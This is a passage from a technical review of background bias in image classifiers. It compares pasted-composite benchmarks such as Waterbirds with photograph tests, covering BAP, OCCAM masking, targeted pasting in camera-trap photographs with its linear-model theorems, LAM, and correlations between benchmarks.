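The vehicle photographs come from NICO++, which sorts photographs by object and context. For pre-training, Zaazou and Thomas cut about 80,000 vehicles out of MS-COCO photographs and pasted them onto scenes and textures. They used cars, buses, aeroplanes, boats, trains and bicycles, but not trucks or motorbikes.

They then trained linear classifiers on four pairs of vehicles, using training data without counterexamples. For one pair, all the cars were on grass and all the trucks on water. BAP raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy on that pair by 30 points over the native encoder, even though BAP's pre-training had not included trucks. Zaazou and Thomas report a similar pattern for bicycles and motorbikes, and a lead of more than 10 points in most comparisons.

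An encoder that had only memorised its pasted vehicles would be unlikely to do this. But trucks look a lot like buses and cars, so the result is only weak evidence about objects that resemble nothing in pre-training. The photographs are also a harder test than the composites, because many of the NICO++ vehicles are partly hidden or cut off by the edge of the picture.

For cars and trucks, the gain was 30 points with a classifier trained on top of the encoder and 6.6 points in the zero-shot test. The native encoder's vectors contain information about the background, and a classifier trained on correlated data tends to use it. This leaves more errors for a remedy to correct, so the choice of test can change the gain as much as switching from composites to photographs.

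### Replacing the anchors with two random targets

One further experiment appears to give the strongest evidence that success on Waterbirds doesn't carry over. Zaazou and Thomas replaced the thousands of anchors with two random perpendicular vectors. Using the same composites as before, they trained CLIP to map every waterbird to one vector and every landbird to the other, whatever the scene.

| Test | Images | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
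|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Pasted | 93.5% | 90.2% |
| Brambling or bulbul | Photographs | 23.1% | 11.7% |
| Ptarmigan or prairie-chicken | Photographs | 14.7% | 7.1% |

Zaazou and Thomas call Waterbirds the "in-distribution" test because pre-training and test both use CUB birds on Places scenes, and they use the photographs as the out-of-distribution test. They conclude that mapping many composites to one point is enough to suppress the background, but the encoder needs the anchors to keep the detailed information that makes it useful elsewhere.

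These tests differ in more than the switch from composites to photographs. All four species here are landbirds, and the modified encoder learned to give all landbirds the same vector. A classifier that receives the same vector for a brambling and a bulbul cannot tell them apart in either kind of image. The collapse would therefore be likely even if Zaazou and Thomas had pasted the bramblings and bulbuls onto Places scenes.

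Two more tests could identify the cause of the collapse. One would use composites of the same four species. If the encoder failed on them too, the loss of detail would be enough to explain the collapse. The other would use photographs of a waterbird and a landbird, such as gulls and crows, each in the other's usual surroundings. The encoder has learned to tell waterbirds from landbirds, so failure on this test would point to the change from composites to photographs.

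The classifiers' averages of 23.1% and 14.7% are far below the 50% or so expected from guessing between two species. An encoder that had removed both the species and the scene should also lead to about 50%. Most of the test photographs reverse the pairing from training, so a classifier that relied on the background would get most of them wrong. The most likely explanation is that information about the background survived in the photographs, and the classifiers used it because little else separated the species. If so, the two-target encoder suppressed backgrounds much better in composites than in photographs.

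An encoder that had lost most of its ability to tell landbirds apart still scored 90.2% on Waterbirds, only 1.6 points below the full method. If Waterbirds were the only test, the anchors would look almost unnecessary.

The control used the same composites and the same two labels as the two-target encoder, yet it reached only 71.4%. Pulling the composites towards fixed targets can therefore account for nearly all of BAP's 20-point lead over the control on Waterbirds, without any contribution from the anchors' content.

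Averaging over scenes also adds less to the Waterbirds score than the theory might suggest. When Zaazou and Thomas made each anchor from 16 composites, worst-group accuracy was 92.1%. With a single composite per anchor, and so no averaging, it was 87.1%.

### Rough masks

Zaazou and Thomas state that BAP does not overfit to segmentation artefacts. To test its sensitivity to masks, they damaged the masks used in pre-training, then evaluated it on Waterbirds without counterexamples. The table gives the results for CLIP.

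| Mask used in pre-training | What changes | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original CUB mask | Nothing | 91.6% |
| Enlarged by 15 pixels | Adds a rim of old background | 89.9% |
| Shrunk by 21 pixels | Removes parts such as bills and tails | 90.5% |
| Rectangle around the bird | Adds everything else inside the rectangle | 82.5% |

Moving the edge in either direction lowers the score by less than two points. The test birds still have their original outlines, so BAP doesn't need pre-training edges that match those in the test images. This counts against the narrowest version of the circularity argument, in which an encoder does well because it has learned one particular kind of cut-out. An encoder could still benefit from sharp boundaries in general, which all four kinds of composite have.

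Rectangles do more damage, probably because they leave some of the original background in the anchors. A rectangle around a gull usually contains some water from the original photograph. The program copies this water into every composite of that gull, so it doesn't average out like the random scenes do, and the second phase trains the encoder to preserve it. Even with rectangles, the result is 11 points higher than the control's 71.4% with good masks.

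Zaazou and Thomas lost little accuracy when they shrank the masks, whereas Roder and Schweighofer saw a sharp drop when their masks kept only squares that the bird filled completely. But Roder and Schweighofer trained the classifier itself on clipped birds, while Zaazou and Thomas trained theirs on the ordinary Waterbirds images after pre-training. That later training could make up for some of the missing bills and tails.

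A few birds are enough if each appears on many scenes. With 50 cut-out birds, each on at least 16 scenes, worst-group accuracy came within 3% of the result with about 5,000 birds. Someone with a new collection of photographs could make 50 masks by hand in an afternoon. But all of these tests used composites, so they don't show whether 50 birds or rough masks would also be enough for photographs.

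### What the encoder loses

BAP teaches an encoder to discard information about scenes, even in pictures without birds. Zaazou and Thomas compared how well the native and BAP versions of CLIP could name the scene, without further training, in Places photographs with no bird pasted onto them.

| Scene | Native CLIP | After BAP |
|---|---|---|
| Ocean | 81% | 1% |
| Rainforest | 79% | 5% |
| Classroom | 93% | 0% |
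| Pond | 90% | 41% |
| Bridge | 92% | 57% |
| Igloo | 93% | 81% |

Across the 24 listed categories, mean accuracy fell from 89% to 27%. Most of the categories that held up best contain a distinct object, such as an igloo or a windmill, but sky also held up.

These are unedited photographs, so BAP's effect on how the encoder represents scenes extends beyond composites, which fits the gains on CounterAnimal and NICO++. The vectors may still contain some information about the scene, though. A classifier trained on them could separate water from grass even if an ocean scene's vector no longer matched the word "ocean".

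The loss matters wherever surroundings help identify an object. Zaazou and Thomas recommend BAP for camera traps and medical images, where a classifier may rely on the location or the scanner. They advise against it for driving, where a red octagon is a stop sign only in a traffic scene. Their recommendation for camera traps assumes that most of the animals are clear enough to identify without their habitat.

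The robustness is also easy to undo. When Zaazou and Thomas continued training the whole encoder on the correlated Waterbirds images, worst-group accuracy dropped sharply. They advise freezing the encoder and training only the classifier.

### Removing the background without training

Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) propose a different remedy, which uses no pasted training images. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, they cut the object out at test time and classify it with an existing model. They call this Object-Centric Classification with Applied Masks (OCCAM).

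First, a segmentation network divides the picture into regions and produces a mask for each object and for the background. For every mask *m*, the program turns the rest of the picture *x* grey, crops it to the region and enlarges the result. Write a(x, m) for this altered picture and p for the class probabilities that CLIP gives it. OCCAM chooses one mask, m*, and its answer is

p(a(x, m*))

This procedure doesn't learn from the benchmark, so a gain can't come from training on images like those in the test. That rules out one way shared construction could raise a score. But the method still relies on the clean split between object and scene. On a composite, a good mask recovers exactly the cut-out that the benchmark's script pasted, and the hard edge may make that mask easier to find.

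The difficult step is choosing the mask, and Rubinstein and colleagues use two rules for it. The first picks the mask that gives the true label the highest probability. This rule cannot be used in practice because it requires knowing the label, but they include it to measure how well classification could work if the choice of mask were solved. The second rule needs no label and picks the mask with the lowest average uncertainty across five CLIP models.

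The table gives results for a large version of CLIP with masks from the segmentation network HQES. The CounterAnimal figure is the difference in accuracy between usual and unusual surroundings, so lower is better.

| Test | Images | No mask | Chosen without the label | Chosen with the true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | Pasted | 83.6% | 86.8% | 96.0% |
| UrbanCars, worst group | Pasted | 87.2% | 95.2% | 100.0% |
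| ImageNet-9, Mixed-Rand | Pasted | 91.9% | 88.6% | 95.2% |
| ImageNet-D, unusual backgrounds | Generated | 17.6% | 60.4% | 68.0% |
| CounterAnimal, difference | Photographs | 15.0 points | 8.8 points | 8.5 points |

The paper's main comparison uses the last column, where OCCAM relies on the label and so could not be used in practice. There, it gains 12.4 points on Waterbirds and classifies every worst-group image in UrbanCars correctly. Without the label, it gains 3.2 points on Waterbirds and falls below plain CLIP on ImageNet-9.

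Using the true label to choose a mask could also inflate the score by selecting a misleading region. In a picture of a waterbird, for example, a mask of the lake might favour "waterbird" more strongly than a mask of the bird. Rubinstein and colleagues checked 100 Waterbirds images for this and found that the rule had missed the bird in only five. The masks supplied with the dataset gave 96.7%, slightly more than the 96.0% from the label rule. The last column is therefore a fair estimate of what good masks can achieve on Waterbirds. The researchers had no such masks for the other benchmarks, and the choice of region may have contributed to the perfect score on UrbanCars in particular.

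When Rubinstein and colleagues picked the mask on which a single CLIP model was most confident, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 78.6%, five points lower than with no mask. Open water probably suggests a seabird quite strongly, so this rule can select a mask of the water and bring back the mistake that masks are meant to prevent.

Rubinstein and colleagues tested how well each rule ranked foreground masks above background ones on ImageNet, which consists of ordinary photographs. The rule that uses the label scored 90.1% and the five-model rule scored 89.6%, where chance is 50%. This small difference was a poor guide to Waterbirds, where the same two rules led to results more than nine points apart.

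The starting level on Waterbirds is also much higher than the 31.5% that Roder and Schweighofer report for CLIP. Rubinstein and colleagues had CLIP choose among the names of individual species, then classed its answer as a land or sea bird. Different versions of CLIP may explain some of the difference between the two results, but the difference still supports the suspicion that the words "landbird" and "waterbird" are part of the problem.

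### Where masks help on images without pasting

OCCAM's largest gain is on ImageNet-D, where an image generator drew objects in unlikely places, such as plates in a swimming pool. Even without the label, accuracy rises by 42.8 points. These images were not made by pasting, so masks can help a great deal even when objects have no pasted outline. Plain CLIP also scored only 17.6%, which left far more room for improvement than on the three pasted tests.

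On CounterAnimal's photographs, choosing the mask without the label reduces the difference in accuracy between usual and unusual surroundings from 15.0 to 8.8 points. Some of this reduction could come from lower accuracy on the photographs with usual surroundings, since choosing the mask this way lowered accuracy on ImageNet-9.

AlphaCLIP is a version of CLIP that receives the mask as an extra channel and still receives the background. With masks chosen by the true label, its accuracy rose from 79.0% to 84.4% in usual surroundings and from 62.0% to 69.2% in unusual ones. Using the true label inflates both of the higher accuracies, and the gap between usual and unusual surroundings shrank by less than two points.

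More than half of CLIP's original difference on CounterAnimal remains under either rule when the background is turned grey. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the photographs in unusual surroundings are simply harder, by about 8 to 10 points. Imperfect masks may account for some of the remaining difference, but even a perfect mask would leave differences in pose, distance and light. In Waterbirds, pose, distance and light come with the cut-out bird and are unrelated to the new background, so removing the background removes its whole effect.

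The remaining difference also varies with the model. It was above five points for every version of CLIP that Rubinstein and colleagues tested. It was about 10 points for one version and about 6 for another, whether or not the researchers removed the background.

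## Pasting animals into camera-trap photographs

A camera trap is a fixed camera triggered by heat or movement. Ecologists use the photographs to monitor wildlife, but a classifier that does well on photographs from the cameras it was trained on often does badly on those from new cameras. In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023), Gao, Sagawa and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by pasting animals onto other backgrounds during training. They tested the network on unedited photographs from cameras not used in training, so recognising pasted edges couldn't help it.

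### The test and its metric

The photographs come from iWildCam2020-WILDS, one of the datasets in *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for changes in data that occur in practice. The task is to name the species in a photograph or label the photograph empty, choosing from 182 classes. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), which compares models' performance on familiar and unfamiliar data, reports 129,809 training photographs from 243 cameras, 8,154 test photographs from the same cameras, and 42,791 test photographs from 48 other cameras.

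The metric is macro F1, the average of a separate score for each class. For one class, the score is

F1 = 2 · TP / (2 · TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the photographs correctly given that label, FP those wrongly given it, and FN those that should have had it but didn't. Suppose that 90 test photographs show impalas and 10 show leopards, and that a classifier gets every impala right but calls eight of the leopards impalas. Its accuracy is 92%. Its F1 is 95.7% for impalas and 33.3% for leopards, so its macro F1 is only 64.5%.

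WILDS uses this metric because rare and endangered species most need accurate monitoring. The metric also makes the score sensitive to a few photographs. With at most 182 classes, a species whose F1 goes from 0 to 100% adds at least half a percentage point to the score, however rarely it appears.

### New cameras and reversed backgrounds

Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds test to break a link that held in training, whereas an ecologist who puts up a new camera isn't trying to break one. Gao and colleagues treat the training and test cameras as random draws from the same pool, and the problem comes from training on too few cameras.

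A fixed camera photographs the same background repeatedly, and networks learn to use that background to identify animals. According to *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), which adapts camera-trap models to British wildlife, this is a large part of why tests at the training cameras overstate accuracy at new ones. If one camera has two trees in view and mostly records giraffes, a network can learn to associate two trees with giraffes, even though that association doesn't hold at other cameras.

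But the same background also shows dry savanna, which makes a giraffe more likely at any camera. Gao and colleagues point out that African elephants are very unlikely to be found in Guatemala. They also show photographs in which the animal is so dark, distant or hidden that a person could hardly identify it without seeing the habitat. Unlike in the Waterbirds test, part of the link between background and label is therefore worth keeping.

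According to WILDS, new cameras also differ in lighting, colour, camera angle, vegetation and how common each animal is. A drop in score at new cameras therefore does not measure only reliance on backgrounds.

### Four kinds of feature

Gao and colleagues sort the contents of a photograph by whether they vary from camera to camera and whether they help predict the species at cameras in general.

| | Helps to predict the species | Does not help |
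|---|---|---|
| Varies between cameras | Habitat (x_robust) | Details of the scene, such as the number of trees (x_spu) |
| Does not vary between cameras | The animal (x_obj) | Which way the animal faces (x_noise) |

Augmentation methods differ in which of these features they randomise. Generic augmentation, such as flipping a picture, changes only x_noise. Domain-invariant augmentation randomises both kinds of background feature (a "domain" is a single camera or other source of data). Gao and colleagues propose targeted augmentation, which randomises x_spu but leaves the habitat unchanged. Background swapping on Waterbirds is closest to the domain-invariant kind.

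### Why more cameras do not always help

To compare these options, Gao and colleagues analyse a simple linear model. Each camera *d* has a list of habitat attributes μ_robust and a list of incidental attributes μ_spu, all drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ². A photograph shows these attributes with some noise, of variance σ². The quantity to be predicted is

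y = β_obj · x_obj + β_robust · μ_robust + noise

so it depends on the animal and the habitat, and not on the incidental attributes. The ratio γ² = τ²/σ² is large when photographs from one camera resemble each other much more than they resemble photographs from elsewhere.

Write D for the number of training cameras, p_robust for the number of habitat attributes, and p_dom for the number of camera attributes of both kinds. The theorems concern excess error, the expected squared error at new cameras beyond that of the best possible linear model. They assume unlimited photographs from each camera. All three contain the same factor:

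K = τ² γ² ‖β_robust‖² / (1 + γ²)

**Theorem 1 (no augmentation).** If there are fewer cameras than camera attributes, then

excess error ≥ K · (1 − D / p_dom)

Each camera supplies only one combination of attributes, however many photographs it takes. With 243 cameras and 505 attributes, the training set never varies along 262 directions in attribute space. The model cannot learn the habitat's effect along those directions, which on average account for a share 1 − D/p_dom of that effect. The same bound applies to generic augmentation, because it adds variety within cameras but no new cameras.

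**Theorem 2 (targeted augmentation).** If γ² > 1, then for any *r* between 0 and 1, and for D greater than 2(p_robust + 2) · log(4 · D · p_robust) / (1 − r)²,

excess error ≤ K · [1/D + 2(p_robust + 2) · log(4 · D · p_robust) / (D · (1 + γ²r)²)]

The bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/D and no longer depends on p_dom. Once augmentation has made the incidental attributes useless, the model has to learn only about the few habitat attributes, which a moderate number of cameras covers well.

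**Theorem 4 (domain-invariant augmentation).** For any number of cameras,

excess error = K

D does not appear in this expression because the augmented images show every animal in every habitat, so the model learns to give the habitat no weight. Adding photographs from a thousand more cameras would not change what it learns, since they would go through the same randomisation. K measures how much the model loses by never using the habitat.

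Gao and colleagues ran simulations with σ² = 0.1, τ² = 1, five habitat attributes and 500 incidental ones. If ‖β_robust‖² is 1 and there are 243 cameras, as in iWildCam, these values give γ² = 10 and K = 10/11, or about 0.909. The condition in Theorem 2 then holds for *r* = 0.3, and for *r* = 0.48 if the number of cameras doubles.

| Training | Excess error, 243 cameras | Excess error, 486 cameras |
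|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | at least 0.472 | at least 0.034 |
| Targeted augmentation | at most 0.032 | at most 0.009 |
| Domain-invariant augmentation | 0.909 | 0.909 |

The best possible linear model has an error of 0.091 from the habitat, because its input is only a noisy measure of the habitat. Adding this to 0.909 gives 1, the total variance that the habitat contributes to *y*. The lower bound of 0.034 is not an estimate of the true error, because the bound falls to zero at 505 cameras whatever that error is. In the simulations, the error without augmentation fell slowly as cameras were added and stayed well above the error with targeted augmentation.

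Nobody has counted the attributes of a real camera's background, so the 5 and the 500 are only illustrative. The model also predicts a number instead of a species, and its targeted augmentation separates habitat from detail perfectly, which no pasting program can do.

### Two rules for pasting

To apply this to photographs, Gao and colleagues needed masks and backgrounds. They took the masks from an earlier release of the data, whose makers had used one network to put a box around each animal and another to trace the outline inside the box. Backgrounds were easier to get than they are for birds, because 48,021 of the training photographs (37%) contain no animals. The program could paste onto these without first cutting out an animal and filling the hole.

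For each photograph of an animal, the program cuts the animal out and pastes it onto a random empty photograph. Gao and colleagues compared choosing from all empty photographs with choosing only from those taken by cameras that had also recorded the species. With this restriction, the program can paste an impala onto a photograph from another camera that has recorded impalas, but not onto one from a Guatemalan forest.

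They trained a ResNet-50 five times with each method. The table gives macro F1.

| Training | Same cameras | New cameras |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 46.5 | 30.2 |
| CutMix | 45.2 | 28.4 |
| RandAugment | 48.9 | 33.3 |
| Pasting onto any background | 47.1 | 34.7 |
| Pasting only where the species has been seen | 50.2 | 36.5 |

Pasting animals onto any background raises the score at new cameras by 4.5 points, and restricting the backgrounds adds another 1.8, a gain nearly three times its standard error. RandAugment, which applies random changes such as rotations and colour shifts, raises the score by 3.1 points without any pasting, so some of the benefit of pasting may come from more varied training images. CutMix lowers the score.

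*Accuracy on the Line* offers a way to tell a general improvement from one specific to new cameras. Across many models, the score at new cameras rises linearly with the score at old ones. RandAugment moves a network along this line. Pasting animals into backgrounds from places where their species has been seen moves it above the line, so the pasting helps more at new cameras than its effect at old ones would predict.

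The order of the methods doesn't fully match the theory. In the linear model with unlimited photographs, randomising every background feature can't do better than no augmentation, yet pasting onto any background clearly did. One explanation is limited data, since domain-invariant augmentation did help when Gao and colleagues simulated small training sets, as long as there were few cameras. Another explanation is that the habitat stayed useful in the actual training. Gao and colleagues pasted each image with a probability they tuned between 0.5 and 0.9, so many animals kept their own background. The 4.5-point gain is therefore evidence about randomising backgrounds only some of the time.

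Gao and colleagues tested whether the second rule works because it preserves habitat. They used rough coordinates, available for about half the locations, to paste animals only within the same country. Macro F1 was practically the same, at 36.7. This supports their explanation but doesn't rule out another. Backgrounds from the same region probably have similar light and vegetation, so pasted edges are less conspicuous on them and may distort training less. An experiment with blended edges could distinguish between these explanations.

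The second rule also has a weakness with species that appear at only one camera. It can only paste them back onto empty photographs from that camera, so the network can go on linking them to the scene. The rule may therefore do little for some of the rarest species, and this should show in macro F1, which weights every species equally.

Pasting could do harm here that it can't do in Waterbirds, where every image has a pasted edge. The program never alters photographs labelled "empty", so every training image with a pasted edge contains an animal. A network that relied on this cue would be more likely to miss animals in unedited photographs. The scores above already reflect any such harm.

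Chang and colleagues had found almost no gain from background swapping in a test on new wildlife cameras. Having real empty scenes may have helped Gao and colleagues, but the two experiments differ in data, networks and metrics, so the reason for the different results is unclear.

### The same idea with sound, and with a stronger network

Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison on recordings of bird calls, with microphones in place of cameras. They turned each recording into a spectrogram, a picture of its frequencies over time, cut out the call and pasted it into a recording without birds. They also varied the colours of the spectrogram to imitate different volume settings. Insects, wind and rain in the background indicate the region, and the regions share few bird species.

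Macro F1 on new microphones was 27.8 without augmentation, 33.7 when calls could be pasted into any recording, and 37.8 when they were pasted only into recordings from their own region. Varying the colours alone gave 26.1, so the gain depends on the pasting. Ignoring the habitat lowered the score by 4.1 points, compared with 1.8 for the cameras, which makes sense if a bird's region rules out most of the other species.

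Pasting helped much less when the network was already better. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a large version of CLIP on iWildCam and got 43.5 at new cameras without augmentation and 45.5 with the second pasting rule. This 2.0-point gain is about a third of the gain with the ResNet-50. Switching from the ResNet-50 to CLIP added 13.3 points without any pasting. CLIP learned from a vast range of pictures, so it probably depends less on the scenery of 243 particular cameras.

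### Why Waterbirds cannot separate the two rules

In the Waterbirds test, the background carries no information about the label, so a classifier loses no accuracy by ignoring it. In the linear model, this corresponds to β_robust = 0, which makes K zero and removes the penalty in Theorem 4. This shows why the test can't detect any harm from ignoring the background. The linear model doesn't describe how a network trained on Waterbirds comes to rely on the background, however, because the training set links background and label by design, while the link in the model arises by chance from having few cameras.

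In the 100% correlation setting of Waterbirds, a program that pasted birds only where their class had been seen would never put a waterbird on land. It would produce no counterexamples, so the network would presumably do about as badly as one with standard training. At new cameras, however, the same restriction improves performance by 1.8 points. Gao and colleagues argue that a swap of animals between Kenya and Guatemala is too unlikely to prepare for in routine monitoring.

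### Getting more from the same pasted images

A later method uses the images from Gao and colleagues' program in a different way. *Consistency Regularization for Domain Generalization with Logit Attribution Matching* (2023) pairs each photograph with its pasted version and penalises the network for treating the two differently. A network of this type calculates a score for each class *y* by adding up features, each multiplied by a weight: Σ f_u(x) · w_uy, where *u* runs over the features. Logit attribution matching (LAM) compares these terms one by one. For a photograph x and its pasted version x̃, it adds to the training loss

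λ · Σ_u [f_u(x) · w_uy − f_u(x̃) · w_uy]²

where *y* is the correct class and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is small if the features that count towards "impala" are the ones that stay the same when the impala moves.

| Training images (ResNet-50) | Simply added to the training set | With LAM |
|---|---|---|
| RandAugment | 33.8 | 36.4 |
| Pasting where the species has been seen | 36.5 | 41.2 |

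The pasted images add 6.3 points when the network just trains on them and 11.0 when LAM compares them with the originals. RandAugment with LAM reaches 36.4, level with ordinary training on pasted images, so the smaller gain is possible without cutting anything out. When both use LAM, pasted images lead RandAugment by 4.8 points. Comparing pasted images with their originals seems to bring out the effect specific to changing the background.

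An older method also uses the pairs, but trains the network to give both images in a pair the same probability for every class. It reached 40.3. With the larger CLIP model in the study, a stronger fine-tuning method scored 46.0 alone, 47.1 with pasted images, and 48.7 with both pasted images and LAM, so pasting alone again added only about a point to CLIP's score.

The method compares outputs only for the correct class because pasting can remove other objects from the image. If a photograph of a giraffe also shows a zebra in the distance, pasting the giraffe into an empty scene removes the zebra. Requiring identical outputs for every class then trains the network to ignore zebras.

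The study tests this with a variant called iWildCam-N, which leaves out empty photographs. A program adds a small cut-out of another species to the background of each of the rest. On this variant, ordinary training on pasted images scores 28.2 and LAM scores 29.8. Matching all the probabilities gained 3.8 points on the original photographs but loses 1.9 points here.

These test images are edited, so iWildCam-N loses the main advantage of the original. An animal with a pasted edge is always the wrong answer in the altered photographs, but the right answer in the pasted training images. This might be why, with ordinary training, pasted images beat RandAugment by only 0.6 points on iWildCam-N, compared with 2.7 on the original test. The variant supports the argument about vanished zebras, but it is poor evidence of how any of these methods would perform on real animals in the distance.

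### Mixing images without a mask

In *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) change the background without cutting anything out. Their method uses the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. The strength of each wave (its amplitude) carries much of the image's overall colour and texture, while its position (its phase) carries most of the shapes.

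The program takes an image from a training camera and one from another camera. It shifts some of the first image's amplitudes towards those of the second, keeps the first image's phase, and converts the result back into a picture x_f. It also makes a plain blend of the two photographs, x_p = (1 − λ₁) · x₁ + λ₁ · x₂. The training image is a mixture of both results:

x̂ = (1 − λ₂) · x_f + λ₂ · x_p

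Macro F1 at new cameras was 36.3, about the same as Gao and colleagues got by pasting. Blending alone gave 29.1, altering the amplitudes alone gave 34.2, and the same training procedure with neither gave 31.2. These images have no pasted outlines and no clean split between animal and scene, so a gain of this size requires neither.

The comparison with pasting is not quite even, however, because Wang and colleagues also allow the network to use unlabelled photographs from the new cameras, which the program mixes into the training images. A field team that has just collected its first photographs could do the same, but Gao and colleagues' network was trained without photographs from the new cameras.

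Wang and colleagues also measured how pasting changes the training images. They trained networks to distinguish photographs of one species at one camera from photographs of the same species at another. Without augmentation, the networks were wrong only 0.7% of the time, which shows how easily the camera can be identified from the background. With pasted images, they were wrong 25.4% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. When both the species and the cameras differed, the error rate rose only from 2.1% to 6.3%. Pasting therefore hides the camera much more than the species, as Gao and colleagues intended. The measurement used only 15 combinations of species and camera.

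### Birds in the right habitat

Nguyen, Chen and Nguyen (2023), in *Leveraging Habitat Information for Fine-grained Bird Identification*, made a similar comparison on CUB, the source of the birds in Waterbirds, and on the larger NABirds collection. The task was to name the species, out of 200 classes in CUB and 555 in NABirds. They removed the birds from the photographs, filled the holes with a neural network and pasted birds onto the resulting scenes under three rules: the scene could come from the bird's own species, from a group of species with similar habitats, or from a group with different habitats. They trained the classifiers on these images and the original photographs.

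The table omits the middle rule. "Ordinary" is accuracy on unedited test photographs, and "black" is accuracy on the same birds cut out and shown on a black background.

| Collection and network | Ordinary: no pasting | Ordinary: own species' scenes | Ordinary: wrong habitats | Black: no pasting | Black: own species' scenes | Black: wrong habitats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, ResNet-50 | 86.8% | 87.0% | 86.3% | 76.1% | 76.8% | 78.9% |
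| CUB, TransFG | 89.2% | 89.4% | 88.9% | 81.7% | 85.5% | 87.0% |
| NABirds, ResNet-50 | 80.2% | 80.7% | 79.2% | 65.2% | 67.4% | 69.2% |
| NABirds, TransFG | 88.4% | 88.8% | 87.8% | 80.8% | 84.3% | 86.0% |

Pasting birds into the wrong habitats lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs by 0.3 to 1.0 points in all four rows, and raises it on black backgrounds by 2.9 to 5.2 points. It would rank as the best of the rules if tested only on black backgrounds and the worst if tested only on photographs. This is the clearest case so far of a test without informative backgrounds missing a drop in accuracy on ordinary photographs.

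The black backgrounds also show some effect of shared construction. When birds are pasted onto scenes from their own species, the scene still indicates the species, so training on these images should do little more to make the network ignore it. But accuracy on black backgrounds still rises, by between 23% and 72% of the gain from pasting birds onto wrong habitats. Part of the improvement may come from having seen cut-out birds before, but pasting also separates each bird from the particular scene behind it, which could help.

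On ordinary photographs, the gains from suitable habitats are small, at 0.1 to 0.8 points across the two better rules. On CUB, 0.2 points is about a dozen photographs, and Nguyen and colleagues do not report how much results vary between runs, so the agreement across both collections and both networks is more convincing than any single figure. The results are less uniform on a harder set that takes many of its photographs from iNaturalist, a website where people post sightings. Wrong habitats lowered scores by about 1.5 points for the NABirds species there but made almost no difference for the CUB species.

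Habitat can help a model identify a bird's species, but it is far from enough on its own. With the birds removed and the holes filled, the ordinary ResNet-50 still named 5.5% of the CUB species correctly, compared with 0.5% for guessing.

### The case for cropping the background away

Wildlife monitoring practice partly conflicts with the argument for keeping the habitat. Many systems first run a detector that draws a box around any animal, then classify only what is inside the box. Ahumada, Beery and colleagues (2024), in *To crop or not to crop*, compared this with classifying whole photographs on a large collection of camera-trap images. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026), which describes an alert system for camera traps, states that cropping improves the accuracy of species classification. *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty*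 (2026) describes cropping as an increasingly common way to make classifiers work at new sites, where they are thought to fail because they overfit to features such as backgrounds.

Cropping discards most of the habitat, which should hurt accuracy if habitat is so useful, but it also enlarges the animal, which matters a great deal when an antelope takes up a small corner of the frame. The box also still contains some grass or leaves. Many of these classifiers serve a single region, too. A model built for British wildlife never has to rule out an elephant, so its species list provides much of the information that habitat would. Cropping and careful pasting may therefore suit different situations, with habitat mattering most for one classifier that covers several continents.

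### Against the strong claim, and what is still missing

Training on pasted images improves results on unedited photographs from new cameras. This contradicts the strong form of the circularity argument, which holds that pasted training images help only on pasted tests. Even the cruder of Gao and colleagues' two rules gains 4.5 points on these photographs, net of any harm from the pasted edges. The bird-call results and the larger gain from LAM with the same images support the same conclusion.

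None of these experiments measures *s*, the share of a Waterbirds gain that comes from the birds' own features. Testing on new cameras doesn't reverse the link between animal and habitat, so the results are little help in predicting how a network would classify a gull in a forest. Nor did anyone test these networks on pasted photographs from the same cameras. Such a test set would be easy to make by moving the animals in the test photographs onto empty frames from other test cameras. It would show how much larger the gain looks when the test photographs are pasted too.

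A second missing control would paste each animal onto an empty photograph from its own camera. The pasted edges would be the same and the light would still vary, but the scene would not change. If this helped almost as much as pasting the animal into a different location, little of the benefit would come from breaking the link between animal and background.

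## Whether benchmarks rank methods alike

If pasting distorts what a benchmark measures, methods that do well on pasted images should often do worse than their rivals on photographs. Researchers can look for this by scoring many methods on many benchmarks and correlating the scores for each pair of benchmarks. Suppose method *i* scores aᵢ on one benchmark and bᵢ on the other, and write ā and b̄ for the averages over all methods. Pearson's correlation is

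r = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √[Σ (aᵢ − ā)² · Σ (bᵢ − b̄)²]

The correlation coefficient is 1 if the pairs of scores lie on a rising line, −1 if they lie on a falling line, and close to 0 if a method's score on one benchmark does not help predict its score on the other.

### One set of scores for many methods

In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 networks to compare 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. For each method and dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, kept the best and reran it three times. This shared procedure makes the scores much easier to compare than figures from separate papers, where standard training alone has scored from 7% to 77% on Waterbirds.

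Two of the 12 datasets that Yang and colleagues call real-world, Waterbirds and ImageNetBG, have pasted test images. ImageNetBG is a version of ImageNet-9. Its test images come from the pasted Mixed-Rand set, but it is easy to mistake for a test on photographs because the networks train on the original photographs. Three of the other image datasets matter here, and all consist of photographs. CelebA has celebrity faces, MetaShift has indoor and outdoor cats and dogs, and NICO++ has 60 kinds of object in six contexts such as grass and water.

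### Waterbirds against the other benchmarks

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, correlated these published scores and found that the benchmarks often disagree. Waterbirds and CelebA are only mildly correlated, and Waterbirds and NICO++ are negatively correlated. The best method on Waterbirds, last-layer retraining (DFR), is the second-worst on NICO++. Bell and colleagues found similar disagreement in the results published with WILDS, but those results cover only four methods, too few for a correlation to mean much.

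The table gives correlations calculated from the worst-group accuracies of the 19 methods in Yang and colleagues' tables. The last column uses each method's rank instead of its score, so a single extreme result has less effect.

| Benchmark compared with Waterbirds | Test images | Pearson's r | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift | Photographs | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| CelebA | Photographs | 0.38 | 0.59 |
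| NICO++ | Photographs | −0.15 | 0.16 |
| ImageNetBG | Pasted | −0.22 | −0.13 |

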